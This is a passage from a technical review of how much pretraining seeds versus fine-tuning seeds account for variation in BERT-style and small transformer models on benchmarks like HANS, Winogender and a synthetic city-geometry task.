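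Sellam and colleagues changed Google's original recipe in a few ways. They used a newer collection of the text because the original one isn't available, trained for twice as many steps, and used long sequences from the start, whereas Google used short ones for the first 90% of training. On most ordinary benchmarks, the original BERT checkpoint scores within the range of the 25 new ones, but on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the new models do better by 1.9 to 2.9 points. The checkpoint behind most research on BERT is therefore not quite typical of models trained with this recipe, and one original checkpoint isn't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from its seed and how much from the changes to the recipe.

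Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint five times on MNLI and tested the models on HANS. On the pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. They plot the individual runs but give no variances, so how much of the variation comes from pretraining seeds remains unknown.

With only five runs per checkpoint, fine-tuning noise could explain a good part of the 20-point range. The highest and lowest of 25 draws from a normal distribution are on average about 3.9 standard deviations apart. If the 20 points are the distance between the best and worst checkpoint averages, those averages have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Fine-tuning noise alone would produce a spread that large if runs from the same checkpoint had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The hundred runs of McCoy and colleagues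 had a larger standard deviation than that on four kinds of HANS pairs, although an average over all kinds should vary less.

Two models from the same MultiBERTs checkpoint agree on individual HANS examples more often than two models from different checkpoints, which is better evidence that pretraining has an effect. Pretraining therefore probably affects results on HANS in BERT-base as well, though the effect could easily be as small as the 16% for BERT-large.

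### The pretraining share on Winogender

The Winogender results allow a better estimate. Accuracy on the test hardly varied between checkpoints (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, with a mean of 0.45.

Sellam and colleagues did not calculate a share, but their two standard deviations, 0.11 for the averages per checkpoint and 0.05 for averages of random sets of five runs, determine one. With B and W again for the variances between and within checkpoints:

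- Averages per checkpoint: B + W/5 = 0.11² = 0.0121
- Averages of random sets of five: (B + W)/5 = 0.05² = 0.0025, so B + W = 0.0125

Subtracting the first equation from the total leaves 4W/5 = 0.0004, so W = 0.0005 and B = 0.0120. The pretraining share is 0.0120 / 0.0125 = 96%.

This figure is imprecise because both standard deviations are rounded to two decimal places. The first could be anything from 0.105 to 0.115, and the second anything from 0.045 to 0.055. Across those ranges, the calculated share runs from 66% to above 100%, which is impossible, so the published numbers are consistent with any share from about two thirds upward. Chance in the choice of the 25 checkpoints adds more uncertainty. If the estimate were 66%, the lower end of the exact interval would be about 50%.

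Two further results suggest that the lower part of this range is more realistic.

In a follow-up in the same paper, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 pronoun models from each of five of the checkpoints. Four of the five checkpoints now looked closer together than they had with five models each, but seed 1 still stood apart, with an average bias of 0.57 compared with 0.37 for seed 0. If pretraining seeds accounted for 96% of the variance, models from one checkpoint would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, and averages of five would already be accurate to about 0.01, so extra models would hardly have moved them. At 66%, the standard deviation within a checkpoint would be 0.07 and the averages would be off by about 0.03, enough to produce a visible change.

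The other comes from Webster and colleagues, who trained the same kind of pronoun model five times from Google's public BERT-base checkpoint. The bias score averaged 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Combining that with the standard deviation of 0.11 between the MultiBERTs averages would put pretraining's share of the variance at 63%. Five runs from a single checkpoint are weak evidence, but they are much more consistent with a share of two thirds than with 96%.

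A Multi-Bootstrap test comparing seed 0 with seed 1 gave p = 0.009, but Sellam and colleagues chose this pair after seeing that seed 1 stood out. Five checkpoints make ten pairs, and the pair with the largest difference will often have a small p-value by chance. Multiplying the p-value by ten, the usual crude correction, gives 0.09.

Winogender's small size may also inflate the share. A correlation of 0.45 computed from 60 occupations has a standard error of about 0.10, roughly as large as the entire spread between checkpoints. Some checkpoints may have learned stereotypes about only these occupations and would show typical correlations on another 60.

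Even a share of two thirds matters for earlier comparisons of models. Webster and colleagues compared two sizes of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, and found bias scores of 0.28 and 0.50 with identical accuracy on pronouns. They fine-tuned each size five times, but each had only one public checkpoint. If ALBERT checkpoints vary as much as the MultiBERTs do, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, two checkpoints from the same recipe will differ by 0.22 or more roughly one time in eight. The gap may well reflect a real difference between the two sizes, but it could also come from different pretraining seeds.

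### Why the shares differ

For their pronoun models, Sellam and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a small two-layer network on its output, instead of fine-tuning BERT in the usual way. The network took BERT's internal activations for a pronoun and a noun, and learned to decide whether the pronoun referred to the noun. The second seed set the network's starting values and the order of its training data.

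All five models from a checkpoint therefore used the same representations. In ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, the fine-tuning seed can affect how more than a hundred million weights are updated, including those that produce the representations. Freezing the encoder removes this source of variation and so tends to raise the pretraining share. The 16% for HANS is the pretraining share when the whole network is fine-tuned, whereas the Winogender share is for a frozen encoder.

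The second seed still matters when the encoder is frozen, though. Webster and colleagues also used a frozen encoder when they found a standard deviation of 0.08 for BERT-base. For their STS-B models, they fine-tuned the whole network and found a standard deviation of 0.09. On these two tests, at least, training only a small network produced almost as much random variation as training the whole network.

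D'Amour and colleagues also measured gender bias in pronoun resolution and got a share of only 26%, which would be a more useful comparison if it were clear whether they froze the encoder. They write that they obtained these models by fine-tuning BERT checkpoints on OntoNotes, and they never mention a frozen encoder. But "fine-tuning" could still mean that the encoder was frozen, because Webster and colleagues also describe their pronoun test as measuring bias after fine-tuning, and they later explain that the pretrained models were "frozen feature extractors". Webster, Wang and Beutel worked on both papers, so both may have used the same software.

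The 2020 results offer some support for this. For ordinary accuracy on pronoun resolution, F was 48.98, which corresponds to a pretraining share of 71%, compared with 19% for STS-B and 3% for MNLI. A small network trained on fixed representations can only do as well as those representations allow, so its accuracy should depend heavily on the checkpoint. Full fine-tuning would probably have reduced the differences between checkpoints more. But BERT checkpoints might just differ more on pronoun resolution than on the other tasks.

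Fortunately, the comparison doesn't depend much on the answer. A share can rise because the models from each checkpoint become more alike or because the checkpoints become more different, and the spreads themselves show which happened here. The 100 pronoun models in the 2020 study had bias scores from 0.26 to 0.51. For 100 roughly normal values, a range of 0.25 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05. Dividing the variance according to the 26% share gives the following rough comparison:

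| Study | Standard deviation between checkpoints | Standard deviation within a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues, 5 checkpoints of BERT-large | about 0.03 | about 0.04 |
| Sellam and colleagues, 25 checkpoints of BERT-base | about 0.10 to 0.11 | about 0.02 to 0.07 |

Variation within a checkpoint was similar in both studies, but variation between checkpoints was about four times as large among the MultiBERTs. So even if only one study froze the encoder, the main reason their pronoun results differ must be something about the checkpoints or the test.

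BERT-large may depend less on its pretraining seed than BERT-base, or the difference may be due to chance. In the follow-up with 25 models per checkpoint, four MultiBERTs checkpoints were fairly close together and one was far from the rest. When a study has only five checkpoints, its estimate of the pretraining share depends heavily on whether they happen to include such an exception. The interval for the 2020 pronoun result extends up to 76% and overlaps with what the MultiBERTs results imply.

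The frozen encoder could plausibly explain part of the larger contrast, between 16% on HANS and two thirds or more on Winogender. The tests themselves probably matter too, since the shares in the 2020 study range from 16% to 55% across stress tests for the same 100 models. Separating these causes would require training on both tasks from one set of checkpoints, with the encoder frozen in half of the runs, which neither study did.

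### Larger collections since then

The measurements in both studies are now mainly of historical interest. BERT is small by current standards, and it fills in missing words instead of writing text from left to right as current language models do. The shares of variation due to pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds may therefore not be the same in current models.

Several groups have since pretrained newer kinds of models with more than one seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with about 7,000 saved checkpoints in all. The paper lists two other collections. In 2021 the Mistral project published ten runs of GPT-2 in two sizes, and in 2024 a group led by Madaan trained ten models with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 design but did not release them.

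A nested grid needs several fine-tuning seeds for each of several pretraining seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues tested their pretrained models directly and trained small classifiers on their representations, without fine-tuning the models. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten of these models at each of two sizes on questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. But they used one fine-tuning seed for all ten models, so we can't tell how much of the range comes from pretraining. Their nested grid of 43 checkpoints used much smaller transformers and a synthetic task.

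## Agreement between models on individual test examples

Two models with the same accuracy can get different examples right. If both score 84%, they may make the same mistakes, or they may have no mistakes in common and differ on 32% of the test. The shares calculated so far are all based on averages over the whole test, so they don't measure how often a new seed changes the answer to a particular question.

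Models fine-tuned with different seeds can have similar accuracy but answer many individual questions differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but pairs of models gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. On one version of RTE, pairs differed on 28%, but accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 points, so some of the runs had probably failed to learn the task at all.

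These five models per task shared one pretrained checkpoint. With several checkpoints, it is possible to divide the disagreement between the two seeds.

### Dividing disagreement between the seeds

On a single test example, each model scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a fraction p of the runs from one checkpoint are right, the variance of their scores is p(1 − p). Two of these runs disagree if the first is right and the second is wrong, or the reverse, so the probability that they disagree is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance.

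Averaged over checkpoints, the disagreement rate of two runs from the same checkpoint, D_same, is therefore twice the within-pretraining variance, or 2W. Two runs from different checkpoints are independent draws from everything the recipe could produce. Their disagreement rate, D_diff, is twice the total variance, or 2(B + W). Dividing one by the other gives

pretraining share = B / (B + W) = 1 − D_same / D_diff

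Suppose runs from half of all checkpoints get an example right 80% of the time, and runs from the other half 20% of the time. Two runs from the same checkpoint then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Over all checkpoints, half of the runs get the example right, so two runs from different checkpoints disagree 50% of the time. The pretraining share is 1 − 0.32 / 0.50 = 36%.

For a whole test, D_same and D_diff are averages over the examples. Examples that every model answers alike add nothing to either average, so the share depends only on the examples on which models disagree. The formula also holds if researchers compare predicted labels, even when there are more than two labels. The disagreement rate is then the sum of one variance per label. Because the formula compares single runs rather than averages of runs, researchers don't have to subtract leftover fine-tuning noise.

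### Agreement among the MultiBERTs

Sellam and colleagues published the agreement rates needed for this calculation. They compared pairs of models fine-tuned from the same MultiBERTs checkpoint with pairs fine-tuned from different checkpoints, with different fine-tuning seeds in both cases. They did not calculate shares, so the last column of the table applies the formula above to their figures.

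| Test | Agreement, same checkpoint | Agreement, different checkpoints | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% | 34% |
| HANS, non-entailment pairs only | 88.3% | 81.9% | 35% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 97.1% | 95.6% | 34% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 95.0% | 93.2% | 26% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 91.5% | 89.7% | 17% |
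| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 15% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 91.7% | 90.4% | 14% |
| RTE | 74.3% | 73.0% | 5% |

Sellam and colleagues report that a new pretraining seed usually lowers agreement by only 1 or 2 points on in-distribution tests, and that the drop is "significantly more pronounced" on challenge sets such as HANS. The drop is indeed larger in percentage points, at 6.4 on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow, compared with 3.5 on MNLI.

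But fine-tuning also causes nearly twice as much disagreement on the HANS pairs as on MNLI. Disagreement between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint rises from 6.4% on MNLI to 11.7% on the HANS pairs, and disagreement between models from different checkpoints rises from 9.9% to 18.1%. Both grow by a factor of 1.8, so the share of disagreement due to pretraining stays at 35%.

In the table, pretraining seeds matter more out of distribution only in the sense that a new one changes more answers on HANS than on MNLI. They don't account for a larger share of the variation. A simple explanation would be that more of the HANS pairs are close calls for these models, so a new seed in either pretraining or fine-tuning is more likely to flip the answer.

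The two shares probably match this closely partly by chance. Sellam and colleagues give no margins of error, and MNLI has three labels where HANS has two, so a switch between "neutral" and "contradiction" counts as disagreement on MNLI but shouldn't on HANS. This is the only comparison in the table that tests the same fine-tuned models both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The other rows come from models trained on other tasks, and their shares differ widely even though all of their tests are in-distribution.

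On RTE, models from different pretraining checkpoints disagree on more than a quarter of the examples, but models from the same checkpoint disagree almost as often, so the pretraining share is only about 5%. This fits the large spread that Dodge and colleagues found among RTE runs from a single checkpoint. The 5% estimate is very imprecise because the RTE validation set has only 277 examples, and the gap of 1.3 points between the two disagreement rates amounts to three or four of them.

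### The same split in ten checkpoints per model size

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, directly calculated the variances for individual predictions. They wanted to know whether larger models are better on every example or only on average, so they had to separate real differences from the noise due to pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They pretrained BERT in five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and fine-tuned each checkpoint five times on each of MNLI, QQP and SST-2, which gave them 50 models per size and task.

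Let c be 1 if a model gets a certain example right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The model's loss is 1 − c, which equals (1 − c)² because c can only be 0 or 1. The expected loss on the example then splits into three parts:

expected loss = Bias² + PretVar + FineVar

- Bias² = (1 − the average of c over all seeds)²
- PretVar = the variance, across pretraining seeds, of the average of c over fine-tuning seeds
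- FineVar = the average, over pretraining seeds, of the variance of c across fine-tuning seeds

PretVar and FineVar are B and W for a single example. Zhong and colleagues correct PretVar for the fine-tuning noise that remains after averaging five runs. The table gives their MNLI results for three of the model sizes, averaged over examples. The last column, added here, gives the share from the disagreement formula.

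| Model | Disagreement, same checkpoint | Disagreement, different checkpoints | Bias² | PretVar | FineVar | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (4 layers) | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 33% |
| BERT-base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 20% |
| BERT-large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 15% |

The two methods agree. For the smallest model, twice FineVar is 7.2% and twice the sum of FineVar and PretVar is 10.6%, which match the disagreement rates up to rounding. PretVar makes up 32%, 19% and 14% of the summed variance, from the smallest model to the largest. Bias and the two variances add up to the average error rate, which for BERT-large is 16.1% (11.1 points of bias, 4.3 of fine-tuning variance and 0.7 of pretraining variance).

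On MNLI, pretraining's share of the variance fell as the models got larger. Across all three tasks, and with a second loss based on the model's confidence in the correct label, fine-tuning variance was two to eight times pretraining variance, so pretraining accounted for 11% to 33% of their sum.

All of these figures are in-distribution, so they don't directly measure variation on stress tests. They are still a useful check on the MultiBERTs, because both studies include BERT-base on MNLI. The pretraining share is 35% for the MultiBERTs and 20% here. Models from different checkpoints disagree about equally often in both studies (9.9% and 10.6%), but models from the same checkpoint disagree less often among the MultiBERTs (6.4% against 8.5%). The lower pretraining share here therefore seems to come from greater variation in fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned for four passes through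 the training data, where Sellam and colleagues made three, and chose from a wider range of settings. They also pretrained on shorter stretches of text. It isn't clear which of these differences matters, but the pretraining share evidently depends on the details of both pretraining and fine-tuning, even for one architecture and one task.

### When changed answers add up to a changed score

Zhong and colleagues found that, for every size of BERT, a new fine-tuning seed changed 7% to 9% of the predictions on MNLI, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Most of the changes cancel out, because some predictions become wrong while others become right. On HANS the changes often don't cancel out, so accuracy can vary widely.

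The average rate at which two models disagree on individual examples is not enough to determine how much accuracy varies between models. For example, suppose models differ on only 1,000 of a test's 10,000 examples, and half of all models get each of those 1,000 right. If a model's results on these examples are independent of each other, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of about 16, so accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. If each model instead gets either all 1,000 right or none, the standard deviation of accuracy is 5 points. In both cases, two models disagree on 5% of the test on average.

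Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, expressed this as a formula. For a test with N examples,

variance of accuracy = (sum of the variances of the N examples + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs of examples) / N²

The covariance of two examples is positive if models that get one right also tend to get the other right. A test with N examples has N variances but about N²/2 covariances, so in a large test even small covariances can add up to more than the variances.

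In ordinary image recognition, the covariances across runs between correctness on one test image and correctness on another are close to zero. Jordan (2023) trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labeled photographs, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*. The network classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If these results were independent, it would classify both images correctly in 21.97% of the runs, and it did so in 21.83%.

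Zhou, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT ten times from one released checkpoint and measured both parts of the variance on a range of tests. The table gives the square root of each part, in points of accuracy, so the columns add up, apart from rounding, only once the values are squared.

| Test | Standard deviation of accuracy | Part from single examples | Part from covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
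| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Stress test: antonyms | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Stress test: word overlap | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Stress test: numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

On MNLI, more than half of the variance in accuracy comes from individual examples varying independently, while on HANS over 99% comes from covariance between examples. The standard deviation of HANS accuracy is 1.51, but it would be 0.10 if the examples varied independently. Accuracy on the 30,000 HANS examples therefore varies as much as it would on a test of about 130 independent examples.

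Zhou, Nie and colleagues attribute the correlations between test examples to the way researchers build such tests. Examples from one template share most of their words and structure, so a model tends to get them all right or all wrong. When they plotted the correlations between HANS examples in template order, clear blocks appeared along template boundaries. They also compared two sets of numerical reasoning problems, one from real-world texts and one generated from synthetic rules. On the natural set, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.66 points, and the variances of individual examples accounted for about 80% of the total variance. On the synthetic set, the standard deviation was 3.47 points, and covariances between examples accounted for about 99% of the variance.

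The example of a single correlated pair is less convincing. Its covariance is 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, which means five runs got both examples right and the other five got both wrong. Many of the roughly 450 million pairs of examples in HANS would reach this covariance by chance.

Errors are also correlated on unfamiliar data that has no templates, so templates can't be the whole explanation. Jordan proved that the variance of a model's true accuracy (its accuracy on an unlimited test) equals the average covariance between its correctness on two random examples. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on new ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan calls the reason unknown. Familiar data may determine the general rules a network learns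 but not how it treats sketches, so that each network does slightly better or worse on sketches as a group. The effect is much smaller than on HANS, which suggests that templates amplify it.

Fine-tuning runs can differ in true accuracy even on in-distribution data. Jordan also fine-tuned two BERT checkpoints 1,000 times each on MRPC and tested them in-distribution. For BERT-base, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Fine-tuning BERT-large on small datasets is unstable, and a run that goes badly loses accuracy on all kinds of examples.

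The covariances between examples, like the variances, have a part that comes from pretraining and a part that comes from fine-tuning. Pretraining's share of the variance in a test score can therefore be very different from its share of the variance in single predictions. Suppose a test has 10,000 examples, and the variance of each prediction is 0.01 from pretraining (B) and 0.04 from fine-tuning (W), so pretraining accounts for 20%. If fine-tuning affects every example independently, it contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 points to accuracy. If the effects of pretraining on any two examples have a correlation of only 0.01, pretraining contributes a standard deviation of 1 point and accounts for 96% of the variance of the score. If instead the effects of fine-tuning were correlated and those of pretraining were independent, pretraining's share could be close to zero.

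A pretraining share of 35% for single predictions on HANS is compatible with the 16% that D'Amour and colleagues' results imply for HANS accuracy, even apart from the difference in models. The ten runs of Zhou, Nie and colleagues show that fine-tuning effects on HANS are strongly correlated across examples. Those runs all started from one checkpoint, so they can't show whether pretraining effects are more or less correlated. Zhong and colleagues also ran their MNLI models on HANS and the stress tests, but published variances only for in-distribution data. Their ten checkpoints per model size, with five runs each, would be enough for a rough estimate of both the pretraining and fine-tuning contributions.

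## Hundreds of small transformers pretrained on a synthetic world

The BERT studies had between five and 25 checkpoints of each kind, because each one took a lot of computing to produce. Yang and Park used transformers (the network design behind BERT and most current language models) small enough to pretrain 278 times. They trained these models on statements about an artificial world instead of English text, so they knew exactly which combinations of facts fine-tuning had left out.

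### A world of cities

The world is a flat map with 5,175 cities. It builds on earlier work by the second author, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), which used 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and added 100 invented ones in the Atlantic Ocean. Every city has two coordinates and a random identifying number, which gives no hint of where the city is.

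The pretraining text consists of short geometric statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities, but it never states the coordinates of these cities. The model learns to predict each statement character by character. To get the distance right for a pair it was not trained on, the model needs something like an internal map. Half of the training examples also define up to four temporary points with explicit coordinates and then state relations involving them.

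Seven kinds of statement make up the data. In Park's version they were:

| Task | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | two cities | a number |
| Triangle area | three cities | a number |
| Angle | three cities | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Compass direction | two cities | one of eight directions |
| Perimeter | several cities | a number |
| Inside | one city and several others | whether the first lies within the area that the others span |
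| Crossing | four cities | whether the line between two of them crosses the line between the other two |

Yang and Park's seven differ slightly from Park's, since Yang and Park mention Manhattan distance (distance along a rectangular street grid), which isn't on Park's list.

Each model has six layers and represents every character with 128 numbers per layer. That works out to roughly 1.6 million weights, about a seventieth as many as BERT-base. Pretraining took 656,000 steps of 128 examples each, or twelve passes through the data. The 278 runs differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data.

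Yang and Park fine-tuned the models on a task that was not part of pretraining. Given four cities, the model must output the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. "Signed" means that clockwise and counterclockwise turns count as different answers. An answer is correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The out-of-distribution test divides the cities into two groups, the Americas and the rest of the world. Pretraining statements mix the groups freely, but the four cities in each fine-tuning example all come from the same group. The test questions combine cities from both groups. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on pairs of lines within the Americas and pairs within Eurasia, then tested on the angle between a line from Lima to Toronto and a line from Paris to Tokyo. The score is the average accuracy over four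 types of mixed question, taken at the best point during fine-tuning.

Yang and Park count a run as generalizing only if this score is above 0.205. Random guessing would give 0.06, and always answering with the most common angle would give 0.10. They set the threshold just above the best score from 30 fine-tuning runs of comparison models whose pretraining data never related an American city to one elsewhere. Those runs scored between 0.05 and 0.20, even though the models had little basis for placing both groups of cities on one map.

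### Similar losses, different generalization

The final pretraining losses of all 278 runs were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, cross-group accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50:

| Cross-group accuracy | Runs | Percentage of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or above | 3 | 1% |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 | 4% |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 | 17% |
| 0.205 or below | 216 | 78% |

Only 15 of the 278 runs reached 0.30 on the mixed questions, and even the best run got half of them wrong. The runs had still learned the task, since the median run answered 89% of new within-group questions correctly. The four groups of runs separated within the first few of 48 rounds of fine-tuning and stayed apart. They also ranked in the same order on each of the four types of mixed question, so no single type is responsible for the result.

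Runs with a lower final pretraining loss tended to generalize better, but the relation was weak, with a correlation of −0.41, which accounts for 17% of the variance. To test whether small differences in loss matter more than they appear to, Yang and Park took 266 of the runs and found the checkpoint at which each one's loss on held-out data first came within 0.005 of 0.960. They then fine-tuned from those checkpoints for half the usual time.

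With loss held equal, cross-group accuracy still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. Of the 266 runs, 53 (20%) exceeded the threshold, compared with 22% of the final checkpoints. Differences in final loss therefore can't explain most of the variation.

The matched checkpoints still differed in training length, from 230,000 steps for the fastest run to the full 656,000 for the slowest. Faster runs generalized slightly better, with a correlation of −0.38 between steps and accuracy. This is nearly as strong as the original correlation with final loss, and both may reflect how quickly a run learns. But differences in training length leave about 85% of the variance in accuracy unexplained.

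Runs' scores at the matched loss had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores at the final checkpoint. Much of the difference between good and bad runs was therefore already present when the loss reached 0.960. The correlation may exaggerate this a little, because the slowest runs reached that loss only near the end of pretraining, so their two checkpoints were almost the same.

### Seven chosen checkpoints and 43 random ones

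Each of the 278 scores comes from a single fine-tuning run, and all the runs used the same fine-tuning seed. To measure the effect of the fine-tuning seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned each of seven checkpoints 14 times.

| Accuracy in the original run | Lowest of 14 | Median | Highest of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or above | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
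| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| 0.205 or below | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| 0.205 or below | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

The pretraining share of 89.9% in this grid (F = 125) is inflated because Yang and Park chose the seven checkpoints from the whole range of outcomes. Two of the seven come from the top 5% of runs, but a random draw of seven would usually include none from that group. Only two come from the runs at or below the threshold, which make up 78% of all runs. As a result, the medians in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.13.

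In the grid of 43 randomly drawn checkpoints, with ten runs each, the standard deviation between checkpoints was 0.036, less than a third of the spread among the seven, and the standard deviation within checkpoints was 0.021. Differences between checkpoints therefore accounted for 73.6% of the variance (F = 28.9), which is the fairer estimate for an ordinary new pretraining seed.

The seven chosen checkpoints are better for showing how the effect of fine-tuning varies with checkpoint quality. They also overrepresent checkpoints that are sensitive to the fine-tuning seed, which raises the variance within checkpoints. Without this overrepresentation, their pretraining share would have been higher than 89.9%.

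Even the 73.6% depends on whether the random sample included any of a few rare checkpoints. If a typical checkpoint in the sample averaged about 0.15, a single one that averaged 0.39, like the best of the seven, would produce a standard deviation of about 0.036 even if the other 42 were identical. The sample therefore probably included none of the three best checkpoints. A random 43 out of 278 would miss all three about 60% of the time. If the sample had included one, the share would have been around 85%. The interval of 64% to 82% calculated earlier doesn't allow for such exceptional checkpoints, because it assumes that checkpoint effects are normally distributed.

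It is also unclear how much of the 73.6% reflects generalization as Yang and Park define it. Most checkpoints score below 0.205, so part of the variance between checkpoints must come from differences among failures, such as one checkpoint averaging 0.07 and another 0.17. A calculation based on whether each run passes the threshold would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Checkpoints near the threshold

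The fine-tuning seed matters much more for some checkpoints than for others. The two worst of the seven never exceeded 0.10 in 14 runs, and the two best never fell below 0.31. For these four, one fine-tuning run would have been enough to tell whether the checkpoint could generalize.

The three checkpoints in between had runs on both sides of the threshold, and their best and worst scores differed by 0.17 to 0.21. One of them usually failed, with a median of 0.129, but reached 0.308 in its best run. It was in the middle group only because its original run happened to go well. Some of the other 46 checkpoints in that group are probably there for the same reason, and some in the bottom group might have passed with another fine-tuning seed.

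Similarly, the best of the seven counted as one of the three runs at 0.40 or above, but its median over 14 runs was 0.392. The highest of 278 single scores tend to come from runs that were lucky in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining, so the full range of 0.07 to 0.50 somewhat overstates how far apart the checkpoints themselves are.

The checkpoints in the middle may be sensitive because their maps only partly join the two groups of cities, and because the order of the fine-tuning data affects how much of each map remains. The grid contains only scores, which aren't enough to confirm this.

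### Initial weights and data order

A good pretraining seed might do well because of its initial weights or its data order. To find out which, Yang and Park took ten seeds from across the range and paired the initial weights of each with the data order of every other, following the design Dodge and colleagues had used for fine-tuning seeds. This required 90 new full-length pretraining runs, each followed by fine-tuning.

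Reusing only the initial weights or only the data order of a high-scoring seed did not reliably produce a high score. The best seed originally scored 0.41, but its initial weights averaged 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initial weights. Across all ten seeds, the original score had a correlation of −0.12 with how well the initial weights did with other data orders, and 0.02 with how well the data order did with other initial weights.

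The two best new combinations also scored higher than the seeds they came from. The best scored 0.36, and its source seeds had scored 0.30 and 0.25. The next best scored 0.35, and its source seeds had scored 0.13 and 0.30.

With only ten seeds, a correlation of −0.12 is compatible with anything from about −0.7 to 0.55, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the initial weights alone. The 90 new combinations offer another check, because three of the ten original seeds had scored 0.30 or above, compared with one in 18 among all the runs. If good initial weights or good data orders kept their advantage when recombined, the new combinations should have done better than ordinary seeds. But 14 of the 90 passed the threshold (16%, against 22% of the original 278) and two reached 0.30 (2%, against 5%). Replacing either the initial weights or the data order therefore seems to be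 much like drawing a new seed.

Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction, in which particular initial weights suit a particular data order. But each combination has only one pretraining run and one fine-tuning run, so other randomness could explain some of the pattern. Even with identical seeds, two pretraining runs may end up with different weights, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order and so round them differently.

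In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured the effect of such rounding in image generators. They scored each generator by FID, which measures how closely a set of its images resembles real photographs. When they retrained a generator 24 times with every seed fixed, the final weights typically differed by 5% to 6%, but the standard deviation of the FID score was only 0.047. When all the seeds varied, it was 0.438. Image generators are very different from the city models, but the result makes it less likely that rounding explains the differences among the city models.

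Dufour and colleagues also varied each source alone. The standard deviation was 0.294 for the initial weights, 0.221 for the data order, and 0.336 for the random noise that this kind of training adds at each step. If the effects were independent and additive, they would combine to about 0.50, somewhat more than the 0.438 they found when everything varied. Each source therefore causes more variation alone than it adds when the others also vary.

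The losses in *Pre-training under infinite compute* show a similar overlap. Varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave nearly as much spread as varying both. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given a standard deviation of 0.0105. The observed value was 0.0082, but with only five models per condition, the difference may be due to chance. Averaging the predictions of several models lowered the loss, and most of this benefit remained when the models differed only in initial weights or only in data order. This suggests that either source of variation is enough to make models differ in their errors.

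These results fit the grid of initial weights and data orders. If changing either one is enough to change the course of training, then how well a set of initial weights does with one data order would not predict how well it does with another, and the same would be true of data orders. However, loss and cross-group accuracy are very different measures. The language models had nearly equal losses whether the initial weights or the data order varied, while the city models differed up to sevenfold in generalization despite having similar losses.

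The overlap may also help explain why earlier studies disagree about which source matters more. Jordan cites one study in which fixing the initial weights made models' predictions more alike but fixing the data order had no effect, and another in which data order had the larger effect.

### How the setup affects the pretraining share

The pretraining share of 74% is much higher than the 16% that D'Amour and colleagues' results imply for HANS, perhaps partly because of the design of the city experiment. None of the fine-tuning examples relates the Americas to the rest of the world, so a model's ability to answer mixed questions must come largely from pretraining. The comparison models, which had no cross-group statements in pretraining, did not pass the threshold in any of their 30 runs. Yang and Park also tested this explanation by changing the representations in the checkpoints, which is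 stronger evidence than the grids provide. The fine-tuning seed may have more influence when the fine-tuning data contains some examples that count against a shortcut, as MNLI does.

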